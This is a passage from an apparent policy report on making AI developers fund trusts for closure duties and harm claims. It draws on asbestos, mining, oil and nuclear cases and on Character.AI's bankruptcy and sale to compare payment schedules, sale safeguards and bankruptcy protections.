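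The yearly limit has kept the fund dependent on James Hardie. In March 2026 the fund held about A$393 million (US$269 million), while Donlevy and Ng expect A$504 million of claims over the next three years. If James Hardie stopped paying, the fund's own money would last a little over two years, but people may still be making claims in 2074. The fund currently has nothing drawn on its government loan but can borrow until November 2030, so taxpayers may still have to lend it money.

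In fiscal 2024 and 2025, James Hardie spent US$421 million buying back its own shares and paid the fund US$191 million. If it had put the US$421 million into the fund instead, the fund would now hold more than twice as much. In July 2025 it bought the decking company AZEK, and its debt rose from US$1.1 billion to US$4.5 billion over the year. In August 2026 it agreed to sell its European Fermacell business for €840 million, and its board authorised another US$250 million in buybacks (James Hardie, 2026). Burns and colleagues had suggested ranking payments into reactor funds ahead of dividends.

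However, there is a good case for gradual payment. Demanding the full A$1.5 billion in 2004 might have crippled James Hardie. Instead it grew, to US$4.8 billion in sales in fiscal 2026. It is aiming for free cash flow, by its own measure, of more than US$500 million in fiscal 2027, over US$200 million more than the year before (James Hardie, 2026). The victims have benefited from this growth because the company still owes them money. But the approach worked because James Hardie had a profitable business that no longer used asbestos. An AI developer that has lost its customers may have no comparable business.

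### Demanding security when the business loses value

Some schemes leave the money in the business until the company weakens. Oil companies that share a field in the UK North Sea can sign decommissioning security agreements, which protect each of them if another can't pay its part of the clean-up. If one company gets into financial trouble, the others can call on its security, and a trust holds the money until the work is finished, according to ACC, an association of company lawyers.

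The difficult part is choosing when a company must provide the security. A simple trigger compares the value of the remaining business, *V*, with the liability, *L*. The company must secure the full liability once

*V* < *kL*,

where *k* is a multiple agreed in advance. A graded version requires security of *kL* − *V*, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of *L*, so the demand grows as the business shrinks. Alberta introduced a scheme along these lines for oil sands and coal mines in 2011. An operator had to post extra security if its assets fell below three times its liabilities, and it also had to build up deposits as its reserves ran low.

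Suppose the example developer's business is always worth twice its yearly revenue. Its value rises from $20 billion in year 1 to $32 billion in year 3, then falls to $24 billion, $12 billion and $4 billion over the next three years. A rule that requires security once the value drops below 1.5 times the liability, or $3.3 billion, never takes effect, and the company fails without having provided any security. Alberta's multiple of three takes effect in year 6, when the required security exceeds that year's revenue.

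A trigger set at six times the liability, or $13.2 billion, fires in year 5. The developer then has to pay $2.2 billion out of $6 billion in revenue. Under the graded version, it owes $1.2 billion in year 5 and the other $1 billion in year 6, which is half of that year's revenue. It might well be unable to pay, and the regulator would again have to decide whether to insist.

Raising the multiple further doesn't solve the problem. The trigger would need a multiple of about 11 to fire in year 4, when the business is worth $24 billion. But it would then also fire in year 1, when the business is worth only $20 billion because it is still growing, so the scheme would require payment at the start.

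An AI company is also harder to value than a mine or an oil field, whose output has a market price. Its value depends on what investors expect from its next models and can fall much faster than revenue. If buyers in year 6 would pay only half a year's revenue for the example developer, it would be worth $1 billion. The trigger at 1.5 times would finally fire, but selling the entire company would cover less than half of the liability.

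A fall in revenue is easier to measure. A rule that applied when yearly revenue dropped 10% below its peak would take effect in year 4, when the example developer's revenue is down 25%. If the developer had been paying the 3% levy until then, it would owe another $1 billion, about 8% of that year's revenue, which is much more realistic than the demands in years 5 and 6.

### Comparing the payment schedules

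The other schedules differ mainly in how much they collect before revenue falls. Ten equal yearly instalments of $220 million would leave the fund short because the company lasts only six years. A James Hardie-style 35% share of free cash flow would raise even less, $630 million, if the example developer has positive free cash flow only in years 3 and 4, totalling $1.8 billion. Three equal payments of about $733 million fill the fund by the end of year 3, while revenue is at its highest.

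If the regulator fills the $0.90 billion duties account first, the shortfalls affect the two accounts as follows.

| Payment rule | Collected before failure | Share of target | Duties account | Claims account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal yearly payments | $2.20 billion | 100% | Full | Full |
| 3% of revenue | $1.80 billion | 82% | Full | 70% full |
| Ten equal yearly payments, cut short after six | $1.32 billion | 60% | Full | 33% full |
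| 35% of free cash flow | $0.63 billion | 29% | 70% full | Empty |
| Full payment when value falls below 6 times the liability | Up to $2.20 billion, due in year 5 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Full payment when value falls below 1.5 times the liability | Nothing | 0% | Empty | Empty |

At a rate of 5.5%, the levy would also have filled the fund by the end of year 3, and at about 3.7% it would have filled it just as the company failed. But the regulator would need to know the company's future revenue to choose the right rate. Three fixed payments only require the company to survive for three years. If it failed after two, the fund would still hold $1.47 billion, twice as much as the levy would have raised by then.

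Three payments would burden a young company more than the levy, because the first would take 7.3% of the example developer's revenue, compared with 3% under the levy. A new developer may not need $2.2 billion of cover yet, because it has released fewer models and has fewer users who could sue. The regulator could base the first payments on what closure would cost at the time, then require the company to make up any increase within a year of each new estimate.

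### How quickly AI developers might decline

A share of free cash flow is a particularly poor basis for setting AI developers' contributions. Developers can have very large revenues and still spend more than they take in, because they buy chips, build data centres and train new models. OpenAI, for example, has grown quickly while making losses. Under James Hardie's formula, a developer in this position would owe nothing, however many people used its models. It could also put off its contributions indefinitely by continuing to expand.

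A company that loses money can still pay if it has investors. The Decoder estimated that OpenAI had roughly $60 billion in investor funds available, and the example developer's whole target would be less than 4% of that. Investors are most willing to provide money while they expect growth, which is also when a regulator can ask a developer for payments with the least risk of causing it to fail. The developer could therefore pay a fixed share of each funding round into the fund until it is full. The Bartz settlement similarly brings forward Anthropic's last instalment if the company raises a large enough round.

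An AI developer may decline faster than a mine. A mine's owner can usually estimate how much ore is left and plan for its closure. An AI model can lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better or cheaper one, and many business customers can switch by changing a few lines of code. Developers already retire individual models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later.

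But a developer can outlast any one model by replacing it and keeping the same customers, and large firms may be slow to move work they have built around one supplier. Chips and data centres also have more alternative uses than a worked-out mine. Mines don't always close gradually either, as the Zortman and Landusky mines showed. No developer of the example's size has yet gone through a full run-down, so any estimate of how fast one would happen is largely a guess.

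How fast revenue falls makes a large difference to some schedules. If the example developer's revenue took six years to fall from $16 billion to $2 billion, passing through $14 billion, $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion, the 3% levy would fill the fund in year 6, with three years to spare. If the company instead failed right after its peak, the levy would have raised $1.2 billion and the ten-year plan $660 million. Three equal payments would have filled the fund in both cases. Since nobody knows which case is more realistic, the regulator should choose the schedule that depends least on how fast revenue falls.

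The example developer would make three yearly payments, filling the duties account first, and a letter of credit would cover the unpaid balance. The remaining payments should fall due immediately if revenue drops 10% below its peak, and the developer should not pay dividends or buy back shares until the fund is full. The regulator should write these conditions into the developer's licence at the start, so that it doesn't have to decide, when the company is already weak, whether to demand the money.

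## Keeping cover in place when the company is sold or split

Suppose the example developer pays the 3% levy and its owners sell it at the end of year 4, when the trust holds $1.56 billion of the $2.2 billion it needs. The business is worth $24 billion, so the sellers could easily cover the missing $0.64 billion. Two years later the company may be unable to, and the sellers will no longer be involved with it. Oil, chemical and coal companies have found several ways to separate liabilities from the money to pay for them, and one AI company recently provided another example.

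### Selling to a company that cannot pay

The Northern Endeavour was a floating oil production vessel in the Timor Sea, northwest of Darwin. The oil company Woodside and its partners began producing oil there in 1999. According to the Wikipedia article *Northern Endeavour*, output fell from 54.3 million barrels in 2000 to 1.4 million in 2015. That year Woodside told regulators it planned to decommission the vessel in 2016, but it instead sold it to Northern Oil & Gas Australia (NOGA), a new company with one director.

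In July 2019, the offshore safety regulator stopped production because of corrosion and faulty safety systems. It also worried that the owner lacked financial assurance for oil spills, according to AOG Digital's *Gov't Stuns Oil Firms with Levy to Decommission Abandoned Timor Sea Field*. NOGA spent all its money trying to restart production, and its creditors voted to liquidate it in February 2020. The liquidators gave up the vessel and wells, leaving the federal government responsible for them. By April 2025 the government had spent more than A$850 million. It has removed the vessel, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the Northern Endeavour* lists nine wells the government still has to plug.

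That A$850 million is about A$4 for each of the 205 million barrels the facility had produced by 2017. The original owners could have set aside that much per barrel while the oil was flowing. If output had stayed at its 2015 level for four years, NOGA would have needed to set aside more than A$150 a barrel to raise the same sum.

### Spinning off the debts

A company can also keep its best business and put its old liabilities into a separate company. Kerr-McGee, an American oil and gas producer, owed large clean-up costs from uranium mining, wood treatment and other businesses that it had mostly closed by the early 2000s. EPA's *Case Summary* describes how Kerr-McGee separated its oil and gas business from these liabilities, which stayed with its chemical business. Nobody would buy the chemical business with the liabilities attached, so in 2006 Kerr-McGee spun it off as a separate company,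 Tronox. A few months later, Anadarko Petroleum bought Kerr-McGee for $18 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

In December 2013, a bankruptcy court ruled that the separation was a fraudulent conveyance. A conveyance is fraudulent if a debtor moves assets to keep them from its creditors, or gives them up for too little and is left unable to pay its debts. The court found that Kerr-McGee had done both. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion, which it paid in January 2015. About $4.4 billion of this was for environmental clean-up and claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. Tronox had settled with environmental regulators for only about $270 million and a share of any money recovered in the lawsuit.

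Courts can therefore undo a bad spin-off, but in this case the money arrived about nine years late. The case also had two things a regulator can't count on: unusually strong evidence, including key documents created in 2005 but dated 2002, and a defendant rich enough to pay.

Kerr-McGee's side argued that the terms lenders had agreed to when financing Tronox showed that the market considered it solvent. The judge rejected this and relied on expert evidence about what Tronox owed. A regulator reviewing the spin-off of an AI business should be similarly careful about treating a high share price as proof of solvency, because investors may know little about claims that nobody has filed yet.

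### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A buyer can get much of what it wants from an AI company without buying the company. Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's two founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Character.AI remained a separate company and kept its users and its liabilities to them.

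Several families sued both companies, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to suicides and psychological harm among teenagers. Their lawyers argued that Google was responsible because the founders had developed the underlying technology there before leaving in 2021. In January 2026, both companies agreed in principle to settle, without disclosing the terms.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, its settlements with five families were not yet final or paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, which cites Reuters. At least one case has since ended, the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, which the parties settled and which was dismissed in October, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Google's share of the settlement money is not public. The families had a second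 defendant, Google, with plenty of money, but people harmed by another developer's model may not have one.

In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, the technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that Google's deal gutted the company, though he accepts that its safety problems began earlier. Character.AI blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company survived for two years after the deal, so the loss of its founders probably only partly explains its bankruptcy.

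The Google deal was still the best opportunity to secure money for claims. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million when it went bankrupt, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. A rule that put 4% of the deal's $2.7 billion into a trust would have secured $108 million, more than the top of that range.

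### Selling the assets without the liabilities

Character.AI's bankruptcy also shows how a buyer can take a business and leave behind the claims against it. On December 2, 2026, the company chose Smirks and Pangs to buy its app, brand and AI models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* describes the buyer as a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. Disney, which had already hired most of the staff, agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. A judge still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

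*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before raising its bid. The contract requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale closes. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expire at closing.

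Anyone harmed before the sale would therefore have to claim against a company that no longer has a business. The two deals would raise $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the low end of the company's estimated liabilities and would also have to cover the fees of the lawyers running the bankruptcy.

### Topping up the fund before closing

The most direct safeguard is a rule that a sale cannot close until the trust is full. In the example developer's sale, $0.64 billion of the $24 billion price would go into the trust and the shareholders would receive $23.36 billion. Without the rule, the shareholders would keep that money too. If the new owner then added nothing to the trust and the company failed, the trust could fund all the continuing duties but only about half of the expected claims.

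Without a compulsory top-up, a weaker buyer can outbid a stronger one because it may fail before it has to pay the money missing from the trust. Suppose the business would be worth $24 billion to each of two bidders if the trust were full, but the trust is $0.64 billion short. The stronger bidder expects to pay the whole shortfall, so it offers $23.36 billion. The weaker bidder has a 50% chance of failing before it pays, so it deducts only $0.32 billion and offers $23.68 billion. The shareholders make an extra $320 million by choosing the weaker bidder. With a compulsory top-up, both bidders would offer $24 billion and the shareholders would gain nothing by choosing the weaker one.

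A top-up is also easier to afford in an early sale. The table uses the example developer's levy and again assumes that the business is worth twice its yearly revenue. The last row uses the distressed price from the previous section.

| Date of sale | Value of the business | Missing from the trust | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 4 | $24 billion | $0.64 billion | 2.7% |
| End of year 5 | $12 billion | $0.46 billion | 3.8% |
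| End of year 6 | $4 billion | $0.40 billion | 10% |
| End of year 6, distressed price | $1 billion | $0.40 billion | 40% |

If the developer had instead made three equal payments, the trust would have been fully funded since year 3. The new estimate at the sale could still raise the target, because the buyer's plans may change the cost. For example, a buyer that intends to install the model on thousands of customers' servers will have far more copies to guard.

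Buyers already negotiate some protection for themselves. When a buyer has identified a problem with an AI company's data or intellectual property, Shumaker recommends getting indemnities from the seller and holding part of the price in escrow. But the seller owes this money to the buyer, and people injured by the model have no right to it, so a regulator should not count it toward the target.

### Consent and replacement security

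A regulator can enforce a top-up only if it learns of the sale before the buyer pays, so the developer's licence should require the regulator's consent to a sale. That requirement needs to cover sales of the company's shares as well as transfers of its licence or assets, as the Northern Endeavour sale shows. NOGA bought all the shares in Talisman, one of the vessel's two owners, and Talisman bought the stake of the other owner, Woodside. The share purchase gave NOGA control of Talisman's original stake, but Talisman remained its legal owner, so a rule that covered only transfers of the licence or the vessel would have missed the change.

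How well a consent requirement works also depends on how well the regulator assesses the buyer. NOGA might have passed a test based on forecasts of its oil income, since it lost that income only when the regulator stopped production. A buyer should have to show that it could pay even if its main product earned nothing.

Requiring the buyer to replace the seller's security before the seller gets it back relies less on forecasts. Investor Tom Clarke's company offered $215 million for a coal mine in Kemmerer, Wyoming, whose bankrupt owner was an affiliate of the coal company Westmoreland. Kemmerer Gazette's *Reclamation funds stall final sale of Kemmerer coal mine* reported that the state had licensed Clarke's company to mine but could not complete the permit transfer until the company proved it could fund the clean-up. The seller remained responsible until then. Creditors of the wider Westmoreland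 group complained in court that the buyer and seller planned to close the sale within days without replacement bonds.

The permit gave the state leverage because a mine cannot legally operate without one. An AI regulator would need similar power over who may offer a model to the public. Otherwise the buyer could start running the model as soon as it received the file, and would have little reason to provide the financial security quickly.

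This safeguard also requires the seller to have security from outside the company. Alpha had covered two of Wyoming's largest coal mines, Eagle Butte and Belle Ayr, with its own promise to pay. After Alpha's bankruptcy, the mines went to a new company, Contura, and a settlement with the federal government required Contura to provide surety bonds and letters of credit instead of its own promise. About a year later, Contura handed the mines to a little-known company called Blackjewel, which took on the clean-up. Bob LeResche, a campaigner against self-guarantees, urged the state to require the same kind of security from Blackjewel before transferring the permits. The state could insist on a like-for-like replacement because Contura's security came from outside the company. If Contura had relied on its own promise, as Alpha had, a like-for-like replacement would have been a promise from Blackjewel,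 a weaker company.

### Calling on former owners and parent companies

Trailing liability lets the state hold a former owner responsible when the current one cannot pay. Australia introduced it for offshore oil and gas after the Northern Endeavour's owner collapsed. Steve Walker, a former North Sea regulator who reviewed the case for the government, had recommended it. According to the energy news site Boiling Cold, he warned that the same thing could happen again as large companies passed on their ageing fields.

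If the rule had existed in 2016, the government could have charged Woodside. Instead, it imposed a levy on every offshore producer in Australia from July 2021, based on each company's oil and gas production. Chevron objected that it would pay the largest share though it had never been involved in the field. Trailing liability puts the cost on companies that profited from the asset and gives a seller a reason to check whether its buyer can pay.

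However, the rule helps only to the extent that the former owner can pay, and it must cover the right company. Repsol, Talisman's parent, sold its shares in Talisman to NOGA. A rule that covered only former licence holders could leave out Repsol, because Talisman held the stake.

Selling an independent AI developer raises a bigger problem, because limited liability protects its former owners, who are funds, employees and members of the public. When they sell all their shares, the buyer gets the company, which still owes the liabilities. Trailing liability would work well if a large technology group sold its AI subsidiary, but would do little in the example developer's sale unless money could be recovered from thousands of former shareholders. It is much easier to take the $0.64 billion out of the price before they receive it.

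A spin-off needs a rule that keeps the parent responsible after it gives up control. Germany passed such a law for nuclear power in 2017. Under that law, a company that controls a reactor operator is liable for the operator's dismantling and waste costs if the operator cannot pay, and it remains liable even if it later gives up control.

Under a similar rule, US regulators could have billed Kerr-McGee for the unpaid clean-up when Tronox failed in 2009, without having to prove that anyone meant to cheat creditors. Anadarko would also have known about the liability when it offered $18 billion for Kerr-McGee. The eventual settlement was 29% of that price, so Anadarko might have offered considerably less.

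### Funds that stay with the asset

Nuclear decommissioning trusts avoid some of these problems because the money stays with the reactor site. When a US reactor is sold, the NRC must approve the licence transfer, and the new licence holder normally takes over the trust. The new owner can use the money to retire the reactor but can't add it to its general funds.

Holtec, which takes over and dismantles closed reactors, says that if it went bankrupt, an independent trustee would keep the money for the site. Any company that acquired the project could use the money for another purpose only with an exemption from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Holtec has an interest in reassuring its neighbours, but federal regulation imposes the restriction, so it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The exemption is a possible weakness, since a new owner short of cash would have good reason to ask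 for one.

A trust that stays with its site after a sale is no larger than it was before. If the work costs more than expected and the new owner has few other assets, the trust falls short by as much as it would have without the sale.

If an AI developer is sold or split, its account for continuing duties should go to whichever company takes on the obligation to guard the weights. Its account for claims should stay available to people harmed before the sale, whichever company they have to sue. Neither the buyer nor the seller should be able to withdraw money just because the business has changed hands. Keeping the two accounts separate from the start would make them much easier to divide if one company bought the models and another remained responsible for the lawsuits.

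### The gap between two insurance policies

A sale can leave a claim uninsured even when both companies have bought cover. The company being sold usually buys tail cover for claims about its conduct before the merger, and the buyer takes out a new policy for conduct afterward. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the insurance lawyer David Halbreich describes "straddle" claims, which involve conduct both before and after the merger. Tail policies often exclude claims that involve any later conduct, while the new policy may exclude them because they also involve earlier conduct.

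AI companies seem especially likely to face such claims because a model usually keeps running through the sale. Suppose the example developer changes hands on June 30, and a user who has been talking to its chatbot since April suffers harm in August. The user's family would probably sue over all of the conversations. The tail insurer could attribute the harm to the conversations in July and August, and the new insurer could attribute it to those in April, May and June.

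Halbreich recommends reading the two policies together before the merger and adding wording that assigns straddle claims to one of them. The companies should also check the new policy's retroactive date, which is the date of the earliest conduct it covers, and try to move it as far back as possible. Even then, if a new claim arises from the same error as one made before the policy began, a related-claims clause may allow the insurer to treat both as a single earlier claim and refuse to pay.

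A regulator could make this wording a condition of its consent. The insurer has to agree to it before the sale closes, because the company will have much less bargaining power once a family has sued.

### Whether the rules prevent useful sales

The main objection to these safeguards is that they can stop sales that would leave everyone better off. A small, specialised company may run an old oil field more cheaply than a large one, and a failing AI business may survive only if someone buys it. Several large oil companies dropped plans to sell ageing fields in Australia once buyers had to show that they could afford to decommission them.

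Some of those sales may have made sense only because the public was bearing part of the risk. The sale of the Northern Endeavour delayed its decommissioning by a few years, then moved the cost from Woodside and Talisman to the government and the rest of the industry. If a seller would have to pay a buyer to take an asset with its liabilities fully funded, selling it without that funding mostly moves the loss to someone else. But some of the dropped sales may have been good ones, and the Australian cases don't show how many good buyers the rules kept out.

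The objection is stronger when the sale really is a rescue. Character.AI planned to close its platform if it could not find a buyer, according to F-NEWS, and it had about 12 million active users. Demanding another $50 million in December 2026 could easily have ended the $24.7 million sale and left the creditors with less. The same $50 million would have been less than 2% of the Google deal in 2024.

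A regulator could therefore allow exceptions for rescues, provided that the trust ends up with at least as much as it would have if the company closed. Suppose that at the end of year 6, the trust is $400 million short and the only offer for the example developer's shares is $100 million. Requiring the full $400 million up front would end the deal and leave the trust with $1.8 billion. If the whole $100 million goes into the trust and the buyer agrees to pay the other $300 million over three years, the trust will have $1.9 billion even if the buyer fails the next day. The shareholders will get nothing, as they would if the company closed.

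This condition makes it harder to disguise an ordinary sale as a rescue, because sellers who are about to receive hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to fill the trust first. The condition also avoids a long argument about whether the buyer's forecasts are realistic, because the trust gains something immediately.

### When copying a model counts as a transfer

Unlike a company that sells a mine, an AI developer can sell a copy of its model and keep the original. Google already has a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. If the court approves the December sales, Disney will have one too, and Smirks and Pangs will own the models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes Disney's licence as perpetual, so Disney's rights will not depend on what the new owner does with the business.

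A rule that applied only to changes of ownership would miss both licences. For the duty to guard weights, a better test is whether another company receives a copy it can run without the developer's help. A customer that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers would not meet this test, and neither would a data centre that stores encrypted weights without the key. A company that receives usable weights would, even if the parties call the deal a licence in their contract. The test should also cover modified versions, or a recipient could avoid it by retraining the model slightly.

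When a developer licenses its weights to another company, there is another copy to guard, and the developer still has its own copies. The example developer should therefore keep its full $0.90 billion duties account, and the recipient should fund the guarding of its copy separately. The regulator could release the developer's money only if the developer certified that it had destroyed all its copies and had no other continuing duties.

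Applying every safeguard to each business customer with a local copy would be excessive, so the regulator could require only notice and a security check for ordinary licences and reserve the top-up for deals that pay out a large part of the developer's value. The regulator should add up everything the other company pays to the developer, its shareholders and its staff over a year or so, so that the parties can't avoid the top-up by splitting one large deal into several small ones. The Google deal would qualify under any sensible threshold. The rule should apply to the payments, not the hiring, because employees are free to change jobs.

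Before any sale closes, the developer should also have to give the regulator a list of everyone who holds a copy of the model. Regulators sometimes order companies to destroy models. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models they had built with personal information collected from young children through the Kurbo programme. Jones notes that state attorneys general cited such cases when they asked the court to keep models trained on sensitive data out of the Character.AI sale. Once several companies have copies, an order against the original developer would not cover the other copies, and a regulator without a list might not know who else has one.

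## Keeping the money available when the company fails

When the example developer fails at the end of year 6, its levy has put $1.8 billion in trust. Outside the trust, the company has $1 billion in assets. It owes $0.8 billion in secured loans, $6 billion in other unsecured debts, and the $2.2 billion of obligations the trust is meant to cover. How much of that $2.2 billion is paid depends on how bankruptcy law ranks creditors and whether the company's creditors can reach the money in the trust.

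### The order of payment

In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of the property the company pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, such as lawyers' fees and the bills for running the business in the meantime, followed by some debts to which Congress has given priority, including certain wages and taxes. General unsecured creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders are paid last.

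People injured by a company's product are usually general unsecured creditors, alongside its suppliers and bondholders, and regulators often are too. GAO explained in its 2005 report on environmental liabilities that the EPA may get priority for money it spends after the bankruptcy filing on property the company still owns. The EPA's claims for costs at other sites usually rank as general unsecured debt, and it often recovers "pennies on the dollar" on them. A regulator that paid to track down copies of a model on customers' servers might also rank as an unsecured creditor and recover little of what it spent.

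Without a trust, the example developer's lenders would take $0.8 billion, leaving $0.2 billion for $8.2 billion of unsecured claims. About $54 million of that would go toward the assured obligations, covering 2.4% of their total. These figures assume that the bankruptcy itself costs nothing, and $100 million in legal fees and other expenses would halve the payment.

Claimants sometimes accept shares because a company doesn't have enough cash to pay them. Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from photos copied from the internet, and people in the photos brought a privacy class action. The company couldn't afford a large judgment, so the settlement gave the class a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025. The class can collect if Clearview goes public or is sold, or it can choose to take a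 percentage of the company's revenue instead.

The class's stake in Clearview was probably worth more than a judgment the company couldn't pay, and its value could rise if the company grew. But shareholders rank behind every creditor, so the class could get nothing if Clearview failed first. The settlement also gave people who objected to the product a financial interest in its success.

### How bankruptcy moves costs to the public

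A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from collecting while the case continues. W. R. Grace, the company mainly responsible for asbestos contamination at Libby, Montana, filed in 2001. Two years later, a court ordered it to repay the EPA $54.5 million for early work at the site, but because of the stay, Grace didn't have to pay until it left bankruptcy. Meanwhile, the EPA's continuing work cost taxpayers about $18 million a year.

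Grace had a business worth saving, and in 2008 it agreed to pay $250 million for the clean-up. Companies that shut down often have few or no assets, and GAO found that in those cases the EPA often decided not to file a claim. The public usually paid unless another company was liable or financial assurance covered the cost. The 142 most expensive sites in the EPA's clean-up programme would cost an average of $140 million each, and by 2005 the EPA was paying all or part of the bill at 60 of them.

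Bankruptcy cases also move faster than clean-ups. The EPA may need years to investigate a site, but it has to give the court an estimate of the clean-up cost before the deadline for claims. If the judge considers the estimate speculative, the agency may recover nothing. Some courts hold that a claim arises when the pollution escapes, so a reorganisation can end the company's liability before the EPA has spent any money.

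People whose injuries develop slowly are in an even weaker position, because the estate may pay out all its money before they can sue. A trust can hold money for them because it can stay open after the bankruptcy case closes.

### Rulings on clean-up duties

Regulators can try to avoid competing with other creditors by demanding that a company do the work instead of paying for it. This failed in Ohio v. Kovacs (1985). William Kovacs had run a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio, and had agreed to a court order to clean it up. When he didn't comply, the state got a receiver to take over his property, and Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy. By then the state could get only money from him, so the US Supreme Court ruled that the clean-up duty was a debt and that bankruptcy cancelled it. The Court added that whoever held the site still had to obey environmental law.

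In Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a bankruptcy trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The bankrupt company, Quanta Resources, had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned the contaminated property because cleaning it would cost more than it was worth. At the New York site, the trustee also removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Court didn't decide whether New York's claim for the roughly $2.5 million it had spent on the clean-up should get priority.

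Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019 in a case about Redwater, a small oil and gas company in Alberta. Redwater's receiver wanted to sell 17 of the company's most productive wells to repay a bank, and to give up most of the rest. The Court ruled five to two that the duty to plug the old wells was not a debt to the regulator, because the regulator was enforcing a public duty and stood to gain nothing financially. Redwater's estate therefore had to deal with the wells before it paid its creditors, including the bank, whose loan was secured.

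If a court treated the example developer's duty to guard the weights as a debt, as in Kovacs, the regulator would collect 2.4% of the cost. Under a rule like Redwater's, the $0.9 billion of continuing duties would come out of the $1 billion in assets first, leaving $0.1 billion for the secured lenders and nothing for injured people. Midlantic would help only if a law already required someone to guard the weights, and only while the estate had money to pay the guards.

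Redwater's rule gives lenders a reason to check that a borrower can meet its public duties, because the cost of any unfunded duty comes out of their collateral. It may also make borrowing more expensive. But no ranking of creditors helps if the estate has no money, and most frontier developers are in the United States, where Kovacs and Midlantic give weaker protection.

### Keeping a trust outside the bankruptcy estate

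When a company files for bankruptcy, all the property and rights it has at that time become part of the bankruptcy estate. The estate therefore includes a reserve in the company's own bank account, even if the company has promised to spend it only on claims, but it does not include money in a properly written trust.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set out suitable terms in 2002 for the trusts that hold money for decommissioning reactors. As states deregulated electricity, some reactor owners no longer had a rate regulator overseeing these trusts, so the NRC took on more of that job. Its rule calls for a trust held in the United States, outside the company, under a written agreement. The trustee must be a government agency or an institution regulated by one.

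The rule also requires every reactor owner to notify the NRC before withdrawing money while the reactor is still in use. After a permanent shutdown, the owner can spend money without giving separate notice each time if the spending falls under a decommissioning plan it has already filed.

Nuclear plant owners objected that nobody had found an improper withdrawal and that contractors wouldn't want to wait 30 days to be paid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission exempted owners that still had a rate regulator from most of the rule. It still required them to give notice, because otherwise they could withdraw money without their rate regulator knowing. An AI regulator could likewise approve every withdrawal made before closure, then let the trustee make routine payments under the closure plan.

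The agreement should limit what each account can pay for. The example developer's duties account would cover only the tasks in its closure plan, and its claims account would cover only judgments, settlements and the cost of handling claims. The trustee should also avoid assets whose value depends on the company, such as the loans that James Hardie's first foundation held.

The company must not have the power to take money back from the trust when it chooses, because its creditors could then claim the same power. The trust can still return unused money to the company, which gives the company a reason to be careful, if the company's right to a surplus begins only when the regulator certifies that the obligations are over. If the company fails before then, its creditors get a claim to whatever may be left in 15 or 30 years, but they can't take money that the trust still needs.

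Payments into the trust also have to be made well before the company files for bankruptcy. US law lets a bankruptcy trustee recover many payments that an insolvent company made to a creditor in the 90 days before filing, if they left that creditor better off than others of the same rank. A court might apply this rule to late payments into the trust. The example developer's levy raises $60 million over year 6, so only about $15 million would be at risk. If the regulator had instead collected the $460 million shortfall in the last few weeks before filing, the trustee could challenge the full amount.

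Courts can also undo a fraudulent conveyance, as in the Kerr-McGee case. The federal time limit is two years, which Congress extended from the one year GAO reported in 2005. Most states allow about four years. A payment that meets a genuine legal obligation is harder to challenge as fraudulent than a voluntary one, which is another reason to put the duty to fund the trust in a statute or licence.

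A letter of credit also provides money from outside the estate, but other creditors may contest any collateral the company gave the bank shortly before failing.

### Compute contracts and other competing claims

With $1.8 billion in trust, the assured obligations are $0.4 billion short, and only that shortfall has to be claimed from the estate alongside the $6 billion of other unsecured debts. The estate pays $12.5 million toward it, which brings the total paid on the obligations to about $1.81 billion, or 82%.

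Other creditors may object that the trust took money that would have gone to them. If the example developer had kept the $1.8 billion until it failed, unsecured creditors would have received 24 cents on the dollar instead of about three. But a company in a long decline would probably have spent much of that money. Lenders and suppliers can also find out about the trust in advance and charge more for the risk, which a stranger injured by a model cannot do.

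The largest competing claims against a frontier developer may come from the companies that supply its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed on November 10, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that the company had third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

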